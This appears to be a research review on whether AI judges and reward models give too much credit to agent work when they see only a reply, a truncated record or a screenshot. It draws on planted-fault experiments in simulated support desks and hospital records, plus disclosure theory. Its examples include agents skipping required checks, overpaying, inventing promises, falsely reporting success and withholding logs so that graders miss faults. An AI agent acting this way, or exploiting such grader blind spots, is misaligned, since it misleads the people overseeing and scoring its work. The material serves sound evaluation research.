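# Do AI graders inflate scores when they see only partial evidence of the work?

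## What does an AI grader see, and what can be missing?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can search the web, run code, edit files, click through a website or call a shop's payment system, and it works step by step until it finishes or something stops it. Increasingly, another AI system, called a grader, judges whether the agent did the work. Graders rarely receive all the evidence. A grader may receive only the agent's closing message, a shortened record of the run, or a few screenshots. The worry is that graders give too much credit when evidence is missing. Whether they do depends on which evidence is missing and on what "too much credit" means, since the phrase covers several different faults.

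### Judges and reward models

A *grader* is any AI system that scores work. (Usage varies: Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, counts code checks and human reviewers as graders too.)

A *judge* is a language model that follows a written prompt to score a piece of work or decide whether it passes. The prompt contains the task, the work, a request for a verdict and often a list of criteria (a rubric). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is any context the designer supplies and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what the model learned in training, only x and C can influence the verdict.

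A *reward model* is a model trained to output a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to the human choice:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

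The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A raw score from such a model therefore has no natural zero, and calling it "too high" requires some outside standard. Other reward models learn from labels (correct or incorrect) and output a probability of success, which is easier to compare with the facts.

Graders are used mainly to measure agents and to train them. To measure an agent, a developer runs it on a few hundred tasks, grades the runs and reports the share that passed. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), for instance, a judge scores each run from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and a weighted combination of those scores becomes the reward. The same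 grader can be used for both purposes. *Graders*, OpenAI's documentation for a feature it is now retiring, describes one set of graders for both evaluation and fine-tuning. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that evaluates models and also trains agents on rewards computed from the final state of the task. A grader's mistakes can therefore distort the reported results for one agent and also affect how the next one is trained.

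Much of the appeal of AI graders is their low cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs around a dollar or more, and one from a leading AI model under a cent. Human grading is also slow. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took roughly 800 hours of human effort to produce 1,019 reliably labelled runs of agents operating computers and phones, which is far too slow for a training process that needs millions of judgements.

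*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. An agent may, for example, act faster than a person can review, or work outside the reviewer's expertise, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim as letting less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

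### One refund, four views

Take an invented case. A customer writes to an online shop: the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked, and could the shop please refund it? The shop's agent has the power to pay refunds, but the written procedure demands an eligibility check first, which looks for such things as an earlier refund on the same order. The run goes like this:

1. The agent looks up the customer. Result: the name and email address match the order.
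2. It looks up the order. Result: one kettle, $48, delivered nine days ago.
3. It opens the refund policy. Result: cracked goods qualify within 30 days; run the eligibility check before paying.
4. It pays a refund of $48. Result: payment accepted.
5. It replies that it has refunded $48 to the customer's card and that the money should arrive within five working days.

The agent should have checked eligibility between steps 3 and 4, but it never did. The customer happened to qualify, so a careful agent would have refunded the same amount and sent an identical reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a test bed for faults like this. It simulates a support desk whose payment tool, like a real payment system, will refund an order that no one has checked.

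The *transcript* is the record of the agent's run, meaning its messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results; many papers say "trajectory" or "trace". The *environment state* is what is true in the files, database or application after the run, whatever the agent says about it. For the kettle, that is one refund of $48 against order 4417. Anthropic illustrates the gap with a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, when the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The *view* is the part of the transcript, the sources and the environment that the grader receives. Four views are common:

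| View | What the grader receives | Does it reveal the skipped check? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | The request and the closing message | No. A correct run would supply exactly the same text |
| Full transcript | The request, four tool calls with their results, the reply | Yes, if the grader compares the calls with the policy |
| Last screenshot | The order page, with "Refunded: $48" on it | No. The page looks the same after a correct run |
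| Transcript plus environment | All of the transcript, and the means to query the shop's records | Yes, and the grader can also confirm that the money moved |

All of these have counterparts in real systems. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a judge whose prompt contains the question, the finished report and one criterion at a time, but not the agent's searches. Factual criteria come with supporting evidence. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains the instruction and the whole trajectory. One method in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the judge the last screenshot and a structured list of the interface elements on it. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that investigate the environment themselves.

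Even a more capable grader can't tell the careless run from the careful one if it sees only the reply. The replies are identical, so over many attempts it must reject both runs equally often. If it rejects the careless run, it is acting on a suspicion that would apply equally to the careful run. The full transcript contains the evidence, but the grader still has to notice something that did not happen, which is harder than spotting an error message.

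Access to the environment lets a grader catch a different failure. Suppose the payment tool returns "accepted" and the bank rejects the payment a minute later. The transcript shows no error, and only the payment records show that no refund exists. But if the eligibility check leaves no entry in the database, a grader that sees only the database will pass the careless run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) similarly points out that the official scoring of OSWorld, a widely used test of agents that operate desktop computers, depends on the final state and ignores how the agent got there.

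The customer got the right money, so whether the agent failed depends on the standard. Someone has to settle that standard before anyone can call a grader generous or harsh. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent requires both a processed refund in the records and a set of tool calls that includes an identity check. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail even a correct answer if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the environment. For the kettle refund, the standard is the shop's written procedure, so the run is a failure.

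### Three kinds of missing evidence

The simplest kind of partial evidence is a record that has been cut short. Agent runs can be very long. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of actions and millions of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Putting all of that into a judge's prompt costs money and may exceed what the model can read at once, so designers keep only the last steps, clip long tool results, or substitute a summary. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a drastic version for coding sessions. A script reduces each session to the first 200 characters of the opening request, the numbers of turns, tool calls and errors, a tally of tools, the types of file touched, any software frameworks it detects, and whether events such as a test run took place. The summary records whether the agent ran tests, but not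 whether they passed. Small cuts can matter as much as big ones. If the kettle shop's policy page is clipped after its first line, the rule about the eligibility check is lost, and even a grader that sees every tool call has no reason to object.

Even when nothing is trimmed, the agent's actions can be missing because the designer chose a view that excludes them, such as the reply alone or the last screenshot. The prompt template for the sample judge in OpenAI's documentation has a variable for tool calls, but the example fills in only a reference answer and the text of the model's output. That is adequate for a quiz question but a poor fit for a refund, because following the right procedure is half of what matters in a refund.

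The remaining kind is a claim that the grader cannot confirm from anything it is shown. The kettle agent promised the money within five working days but never looked up how long the bank takes, so a complete transcript can't confirm the promise any more than a short one can. You et al. trace such gaps either to the state of the world outside the record, such as files, databases or live web pages, or to facts the grader does not know, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine matches current prescribing information.

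Each kind of missing evidence needs a different remedy. A grader needs a longer excerpt when the record is cut short, a different view when actions are hidden, and evidence from another source when a claim can't be confirmed. Views often have more than one of these gaps. For example, the coding summary in *Our Own Jev* truncates the request and replaces the actions with counts.

A grader can also easily confuse a transcript that was cut short with work that stopped early. Agents do leave tasks unfinished. Kirgis and colleagues list the ways a run can end: the agent judges that it is done, or it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. If the kettle agent reaches its cost cap just after reading the policy, it has paid no refund and sent no reply, and a grader that sees the full transcript is right to fail the run. If the agent instead did everything properly, including the check, but the grader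 receives only the first three steps, the grader sees the same text but should pass the run. It cannot tell the two cases apart unless the designer marks the cut. One of the faults in Mohammadi's test bed is an agent that stops before acting and sends a holding message. There, a grader with the whole transcript can see that the work is unfinished, and no evidence is missing.

### What "too generous" can mean

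A *false pass* is failed work that the grader accepts, and a *false fail* is successful work that it rejects. *Score inflation* means that the average score is higher than the true results justify. *Discrimination* is how well a grader separates good work from bad. With pass-or-fail verdicts, one can compute it as the pass rate among successful runs minus the pass rate among failed runs. A perfect grader reaches 100 percentage points, while a grader that passes both kinds of run at the same rate gets zero.

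People often run these together, and ten invented runs are enough to pull them apart. Five runs succeeded and five failed.

| Run | True result | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | pass | pass |
| 2 | success | pass | pass |
| 3 | success | pass | pass |
| 4 | success | fail (false fail) | pass |
| 5 | success | fail (false fail) | pass |
| 6 | failure | pass (false pass) | pass (false pass) |
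| 7 | failure | pass (false pass) | pass (false pass) |
| 8 | failure | fail | pass (false pass) |
| 9 | failure | fail | pass (false pass) |
| 10 | failure | fail | fail |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** | **90%** |

Grader A gets four of its ten verdicts wrong, but its average is exactly right because its two false passes and two false fails cancel out. Grader B also gets four verdicts wrong, but all four are false passes, so it inflates the score by 40 points. Both graders have a discrimination of 20 points, measured as the pass rate for successful runs minus the pass rate for failed ones (60% minus 40% for A, 100% minus 80% for B). Neither is much good at telling a successful run from a failed one, though the averages alone would make A look excellent and B terrible.

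A grader can also inflate scores while still telling better work from worse. If it scores work from 0 to 10 and adds a point to everything, it raises the average but doesn't change the ranking. If the pass mark is 7, though, every run that deserved a 6 becomes a false pass.

How much each fault matters depends on how the grades are used. A company that publishes a pass rate needs the average to be right, and grader A's average is, by luck. A shop that wants to know which refunds broke its procedure needs the individual verdicts to be right. In training, a uniform bonus may do no harm. One common method that Lambert describes has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score R with the average score M of the other attempts. Adding a constant c to every score makes the comparison (R + c) − (M + c), which is still R − M. Differences between attempts do affect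 the comparison, but a grader that sees only the reply has no evidence to tell the careless refund from the careful one.

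## What score does incomplete evidence justify?

A grader that sees only the kettle agent's reply still has to give a verdict. Whether that verdict is too generous depends on what the best possible grader would have given on the same evidence.

### Identical views get identical verdicts

The careful refund and the careless one, with their identical replies, are an instance of a general limit. Write V(τ) for the view that a grader receives of a run τ. Suppose the grader has no other source of information, and two runs produce the same view, so that V(τ₁) = V(τ₂). Then for every possible verdict v,

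P(verdict = v | τ₁) = P(verdict = v | τ₂).

Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality: processing a signal, however cleverly, cannot add information about where the signal came from.

Mohammadi checked this on the simulated support desk by planting faults in correct runs. In 151 cases, the fault left the reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply, with random sampling turned off, gave the faulty run and the correct original the same verdict, confidence and written rationale in all 151.

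The limit also applies when the missing evidence is a source document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who wanted to know what people usually pay to put a second floor on a house. The system looked up three passages, then replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the same judge flagged the answer once it could read the passages. The same answer would have been correct if the passages had contained nothing about cost.

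A grader's view can omit much of the evidence without making the verdict wrong. Kumar and colleagues require that any two situations that look the same to the grader deserve the same verdict. The kettle grader doesn't need most of the order page, but it needs evidence of whether an eligibility check came before the payment. In their experiments, a judge shown the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) that it achieved with the whole source.

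Real graders can also draw on what they learned in training. A judge that knows something about building costs might suspect the answer about the second floor. Kumar and colleagues measured how much this helps on a benchmark where people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. Without the documents, three judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and on bad items) of 56.5% to 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With the documents, they reached 77.5% to 79.5%. So background knowledge and wording helped a little, and paying 10 to 17 times as much for a judge did not make up for the missing document. Kumar and colleagues warn that three similar scores do not establish a ceiling for all judges. Mohammadi notes that the limit also does not apply to a judge that can look things up or query the shop's records.

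### Missing evidence does not fix the direction of the error

According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that lacks the deciding facts falls back on its prior beliefs and may then penalise valid work simply because the approach is unfamiliar. That would make its score too low. Whether a score ends up too low or too high depends on how two numbers compare.

Suppose the view carries no trace of whether the run succeeded. The grader passes a share c of all runs, and a share s truly succeeded. Since the grader cannot tell the two groups apart, it passes both at the rate c. False passes then make up (1 − s)c of all runs and false fails make up s(1 − c). The error in the average is the difference:

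(1 − s)c − s(1 − c) = c − s.

The grader inflates the average when c exceeds s and deflates it when c is below s. If 60% of runs succeed, a grader with zero discrimination overstates the success rate by 30 percentage points if it passes 90% of runs, and understates it by 20 if it passes 40%.

The value of c depends on the prompt, the model and the type of task, so hiding the evidence does not determine it. In the prompt, Mohammadi told the reply-only judge that unseen steps are not evidence of failure, which sounds like an instruction to be lenient. The judge still flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged 23 of the same 100.

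The rate also varied widely between types of case. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent had to refer the request to a person because, for example, the refund window had expired. If an agent handled 60% of each type properly and its faults never showed in the reply, then at those rates the judge would pass about 24% of the refunds and all of the referrals. With the same kind of view in both cases, it would score the agent 36 points too low on refunds and 40 points too high on referrals.

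### What a reported success is worth

Most views carry some information. Agents announce success more often when they have succeeded, so even a closing message is worth something.

Take 1,000 runs by an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. It reports success after every real success and also after 45% of its failures. The 600 successes produce 600 reports and the 400 failures produce another 180. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reported success is real is

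P(success | report) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45) = 0.6 / 0.78 ≈ 0.77.

A grader that passes every reported success and fails everything else will publish a pass rate of 78%, which is 18 points too high. The rate is inflated because each reported success has only a 77% chance of being true, but the grader counts it as a full pass. A grader can inflate scores this way without being gullible. Because each report is more likely true than false, rejecting some of them would on average add more false fails than it removed false passes, so no grader with the same evidence could expect to make fewer mistakes.

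The same rounding can also make the score too low. Suppose a weaker agent with the same reporting habits succeeds in 300 of 1,000 runs. It reports success for those 300 runs and for 315 of its 700 failures, so only 49% of its reported successes are true. A grader designed to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore fail every run, which gives a score of 0% when the true success rate is 30%.

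Fractional scores avoid this problem. If the grader gives each of the first agent's reported successes 0.77 and everything else 0, the average is 0.78 × 0.77, or 60%, which is the agent's true success rate. This works in general because the probability of success given the view, averaged over all the runs, always equals the overall success rate. That probability is the score that incomplete evidence justifies, and it is the natural standard for measuring inflation. A grader cannot determine it from the view alone, because it depends on how often this agent succeeds and how often its failures look like successes. Someone has to estimate those rates, for example by checking a sample of runs in full, and then correct the average.

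Passing every reported success can also rank a worse agent above a better one. If f is the share of failures that an agent reports as successes, its score is inflated by (1 − s)f. The agent above scores 78%. A better and more honest agent, which succeeds 70% of the time and reports 10% of its failures as successes, scores only 73%.

### Credit it, deny it or abstain

Rubrics often contain a requirement that the grader can't confirm or rule out from the evidence it sees, such as the eligibility check when it sees only the reply. The designer can tell the grader to give credit for the requirement, deny credit, or abstain by reporting that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

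Which is best depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the agent met the requirement, given the view. Crediting it costs (1 − p) × A on average, where A is the cost of a false pass. Denying it costs p × B, where B is the cost of a false fail. Abstaining costs a fixed amount R, perhaps the price of having a person look. With p at 0.77 and some invented costs, each policy wins in turn:

| False pass (A) | False fail (B) | Abstention (R) | Credit it | Deny it | Abstain | Cheapest |
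|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 1.00 | Credit it |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 1.00 | Abstain |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 2.00 | Deny it |

When both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1, this reduces to a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970: accept if p is above 1 − R, reject if p is below R, and abstain in between. With R at 0.2, a reported success at 77% falls just inside the range for abstaining. The rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold p falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. At R = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore seems to go too far in objecting that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, and that they never are in practice.

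The policies also affect the average differently. For requirements that the agent met 77% of the time, crediting all of them overstates the rate by 23 points and denying all of them understates it by 77. Abstention removes cases from the average, which can be just as misleading. If the grader abstains on all 780 reported successes in the earlier example, it decides only the 220 admitted failures. It grades all of those correctly, yet the pass rate among decided runs is 0%. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses two figures to describe a judge that can abstain, its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. In this example, coverage is 22% and the error rate is zero.

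*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) suggests that requiring judges to check whether the evidence is sufficient reduces wrong verdicts but leaves many more cases without a verdict. Seven models judged recorded runs from four benchmarks, once from the full record and once with some of the evidence hidden. In one version, a single high-level action replaced several detailed steps and their results. Among cases judged correctly on the full record, judges that simply gave a verdict got 15.8% wrong in this version and gave no usable verdict on 0.7%. Judges that first had to identify the visible evidence and decide whether it was sufficient got 10.6% wrong and gave no verdict on 24.0%. Adding a second round of self-review lowered the errors to 9.4% and raised the missing verdicts to 39.9%.

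The evidence-checking judges gave wrong verdicts 5.2 points less often than the plain judges, but they gave no verdict 23.3 points more often. On these figures, the cautious policy is better only if a wrong verdict does more than about four and a half times as much harm as an abstention. This estimate is rough because, as Sheshanarayana and Goli caution, the judges were correct on different runs to begin with. The comparison also leaves out runs that a judge got wrong even with the full record, where abstaining might have helped.

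Designers can also force abstentions with fixed rules, but these can discard correct verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined rules that override a judge's verdict with "not enough information". Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In some of the overridden replies, the judge called a claim supported even though it had marked every passage it assessed as refuting the claim. Following those passage assessments would have given the right answer in 19 of 27 such cases. Leaving the decision to the model is not obviously safer. Earlier research summarised in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found that large models tend to give a wrong answer when they should abstain, while small models sometimes abstain even when the evidence is sufficient.

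### When the worker chooses what to leave out

So far, p has stood for whatever the view justifies. But a gap in the evidence can itself be informative, depending on how it arose.

Suppose a logging fault deletes the record of the eligibility check from one run in ten, regardless of what happened in the run. The record is then equally likely to be missing after good and bad work, so the grader should keep its earlier estimate. If agents perform the check 60% of the time, a run with a missing record should score 60%.

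Now suppose the agent decides which logs to attach. Agents that did the check attach the proof 80% of the time, and agents that skipped it have no proof to attach. Out of 1,000 runs, 120 with the check and 400 without it have no proof attached. If a run has no proof attached, the probability that the agent did the check is 120/520, or 23%, so crediting the requirement would now be a serious mistake.

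The absence of a report can be evidence of success too. If a payment tool reports an error in 90% of failed payments and never otherwise, and 60% of payments succeed, then the absence of an error raises the probability of success from 60% to 94%. Missing evidence can be informative even when nobody chose to leave it out. If runs that go wrong tend to be longer, a length limit will cut off failed runs more often than successful ones.

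Economists have studied deliberate omission since around 1980. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may conceal facts but cannot lie about them. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing strategy, and the buyer draws sensible conclusions from any report. Milgrom proves that the buyer then assumes anything withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper, as Milgrom acknowledges.

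For example, suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10. If they all stay silent, buyers expect the average, 5.5, so the sellers with 6 or more gain by revealing their quality. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has a quality of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. The seller with 3 follows, and then the seller with 2, until only the worst seller is left, with nothing to gain by revealing. Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the fact that a salesman will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would, so the buyer's estimates are never too low. They must also be right on average, as with the fractional scores above, so they can't be too high either.

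Applied to grading, the argument says to deny credit for anything the agent could have shown and didn't. But its assumptions are demanding:

- **Reports may be vague but never false.** This is plausible for logs that the shop's tools write automatically. It fails for the agent's own closing message.
- **Disclosure costs nothing.** A reply to a customer is a poor place to list internal checks, so a careful agent may leave them out for good reason.
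- **The buyer can detect that something is missing.** In Milgrom's model the buyer can verify even the statement that the seller has reported everything. A grader often does not know what evidence exists.

The kettle reply fails the last two of these. Careful and careless agents send the same message, so not mentioning the eligibility check is no evidence of whether the agent did it. But if the shop requires every agent to attach the result of the check, a missing result is informative, because an agent that did the check could easily have attached it.

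Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the facts, much like a grader with limited room in its prompt. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A grader that reads an agent's selected highlights should be similarly sceptical about what the agent left out, but it need not assume the worst.

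People do not reliably manage this level of suspicion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about how the other side would act, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The study tested people, so it cannot show how a language model treats missing evidence. But a judge with a fixed prompt typically grades each run afresh and gets no feedback on which of its earlier passes were mistaken, so it lacks what the players seem to have needed.

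## Do graders pass failed work when they cannot see the agent's actions?

Graders that cannot see the agent's actions pass much of the failed work, and in the best controlled experiments they also reject much of the good work. A grader cannot distinguish runs that look the same to it, but only an experiment can show how often it passes them. Such experiments are easy to misread. A grader that rejects a third of all work, good or bad, will reject about a third of the failures, and a careless evaluator will report this as detection.

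### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi's simulated support desk is the most careful test so far. The agent has seven tools and an eight-point written procedure. In two of the six kinds of case, the customer is due a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent should refer the request to a person because the refund window has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it.

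A fixed script plays the agent and follows the procedure every time. A second program changes one step of a correct run and replays it, so every tool result still comes from the simulation. Each faulty run comes with an exact record of its fault and the correct run it was made from, so nobody has to label the runs by hand. The set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, and we call these hidden faults.

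Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on one workstation. The reply-only judge saw only the request and the final reply. The step-checking judge also saw every thought, tool call and result, and was prompted to check each step against the procedure. A judge *flags* a run by calling it faulty.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge flags | Its paired discrimination | Step-checking judge flags |
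|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 points | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 points | 100% |
| Pays the refund without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 points | 100% |
| Refunds more than the check authorised | No | 76% | 0 points | 100% |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
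| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 points | 18% |
| None (correct runs) | – | 33% | – | 0% |

*Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct twins that it flags. As with ordinary discrimination, 100 points is perfect and zero means that the judge treats good and bad runs alike. (The paired figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose twin was among the 100 correct runs judged.)

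### Recall without detection

In 50 runs, the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 17 of them, a recall of 34%. Each run had a correct twin with an identical reply, so the judge also flagged the twins of those 17 runs and none of the other 33 twins.

The recall figures range from 34% to 76% because the faults occur in different kinds of case. The judge flagged 23 of 34 correct refunds but only 10 of 66 correct referrals. Two of the faults, skipping the check before a payment and paying the wrong amount, can occur only when the agent pays a refund, so they fall in cases that the judge tends to flag anyway. The two faults with 34% recall occur in all six kinds of case. The judge can't spot either wrong amounts or wrong lookups, although the recall figures alone might suggest that it is better at spotting wrong amounts.

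Comparing the faulty runs with the correct runs as a group doesn't fix this. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 hidden faults (54.5%) and 33% of the correct runs. That 21.5-point difference arises only because refunds are more common among the faulty runs, so it isn't evidence of skill. Likewise, a grader can seem to detect an agent's ordinary failures if the agent fails more often on the kinds of task the grader tends to flag.

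It also does not help to separate the faults that led to a wrong outcome from those that did not. The reply-only judge had a recall of 84% on the first group and 45% on the second. Mohammadi found that pairing reduced these figures to 39 and 5 points, all from the two faults that change the reply.

A judge that sees all the evidence can also fail to tell failed runs from correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model given the same step-checking prompt, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about −1 point.

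### False passes and false fails together

The reply-only judge passed 91 of the 200 hidden faults. A shop that relied on it would miss nearly half of these faults and send a third of its properly handled cases back for review.

When it could see the agent's steps, the same model flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only about 55% of the model's flags would be correct.

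The step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises. To create each one, the program added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply, such as a statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge flagged an apology voucher all 8 times, but the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run with the cancelled subscription, it went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. It had the evidence it needed but did not check the reply against it.

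### The view or the instruction?

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw. The reply-only judge had instructions to flag a run only if the reply itself gave a reason, and not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. To separate the two influences, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of view and instructions on the original 400 runs and another 41 correct twins.

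| What the judge sees | What it is told to do | Paired discrimination on hidden faults | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 points | 32 of 141 |
| Reply only | Check each step | About 0 points | 22 of 141 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 69 points | 0 of 141 |
| All steps | Check each step | 100 points | 0 of 141 |

No instruction compensated for hiding the agent's steps from the judge. When the judge could see the steps, the instruction affected how often it flagged some faults but not others. When told to judge the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds with a missing check or a wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, perhaps because neither fault had changed what the customer received.

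Both reply-only prompts contained the line about unseen steps, so the experiment did not test that line's effect. Even with the line, the judge flagged between 16% and 23% of correct runs, and it might have flagged more without it.

The pass rate from a reply-only judge can also change a lot after a routine software update. The four-way test was a rerun on newer software, two months after the original test. The agent's work, the model, the prompt and the random seed were the same, and random sampling was off both times, but the reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four hidden faults fell from between 34% and 76% to between 20% and 26%, so it passed at least 74% of the runs with each fault. Its paired discrimination was zero both times. The step-checking judge changed only 8 verdicts, none of them on a hidden fault or a correct run.

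### How often are real failures hidden?

Except for the zero on hidden faults, these numbers could differ in other settings, because they come from one simulated desk, two small models and faults planted one at a time.

The program that planted the faults also determined how many were hidden. In 75 of the 200 hidden faults, the agent refunded the full price but its reply still gave the lower, authorised amount. A real agent would probably report what it had paid. When Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent, the model stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 refund replies.

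That trial had 60 runs, and an automatic rule checker found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. Of the 47 runs that the checker passed, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged 4. These counts are small, the checker cannot detect two of the six kinds of fault, and the model was judging its own work. Still, all 13 failures were of a kind that tends to show in the reply, and on these the reply-only judge was not obviously worse.

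### A replication with patient records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same design to agents that look up test results and order drugs in a simulated hospital record system. The study planted eight kinds of error in correct runs, such as a tenfold overdose, an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. This produced 416 faulty runs, which six openly available models judged. With a prompt that asked for an overall assessment, the average results were:

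| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 1 point | 56% |
| Also the tool calls | 49 points | 10 points | 44% |
| Also the results and the agent's reasoning | 80 points | 69 points | 8% |

Here too, missing evidence made the judges too harsh on correct runs as well as worse at catching errors. They flagged more than half of the correct runs when they saw only the answer, and 44% when they saw the tool calls without the results. Changing the judges' instructions without changing what they saw moved paired discrimination by at most 10 points. Judges that saw only the answer also failed on errors that changed the answer, probably because a misreported laboratory value can look as plausible as the true one.

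The study also shows how recall can mislead. Twelve of the planted errors could have caused permanent harm or death. All twelve left the answer unchanged, so judges that saw only the answer were about as likely to flag the correct versions as the flawed ones. These judges missed 11% of the twelve errors and judges with the full record missed 8%, so recall alone makes the two look almost equally safe.

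The benchmark's own automatic grader, which checks answers and orders, accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. Judges with the full record flagged 95% of these runs. They did much worse on misreported values, with a paired discrimination of 45 points. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for mistaken passes. In nine of them, the judge identified that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

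### Evidence from larger models

Neither study used the strongest commercial models, which might flag fewer correct runs or make better use of a full record. The evidence on larger models comes from tests with different designs.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two AI graders scored a failed response far too high. An agent had to search a simulated company's files to find out whether someone had created a certain page on a certain date. It answered that the page did not exist, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Seeing only the question and the answer, Kimi-K2.6 gave the response 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 gave it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 even credited the agent with checking all the activity on that date. An automatic comparison of the recorded search with the places the agent should have looked gave 0.273, and the answer itself scored zero. Flynt suggests that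 such failures are common, but this is a single case with no correct answer to the same question for comparison, so it cannot show how often graders make this mistake or whether they would have scored a correct answer higher.

In a larger comparison, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) had three models find where functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the 1,917 resulting runs with and without the record of tool calls, and accepted only 6.4% of the answers when it had the record. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the record, because the judge's task also changed. It had to decide whether the record supported every claim when it saw the record, and whether the answer was correct when it did not. An agent can answer correctly from memory without opening the right file, and most of the correct answers in this study lacked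 support in the files the agent had read.

The verdicts without the record are informative on their own, because the true answers are known. Elkoussy and Perez report how often the judge agreed with the truth and how often its "correct" verdicts were right. From these figures one can work out how many answers it accepted. For agents with the default prompt, the results are:

| Model acting as the agent | Answers truly correct | Answers the judge accepted |
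|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | About 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50% | About 20% |
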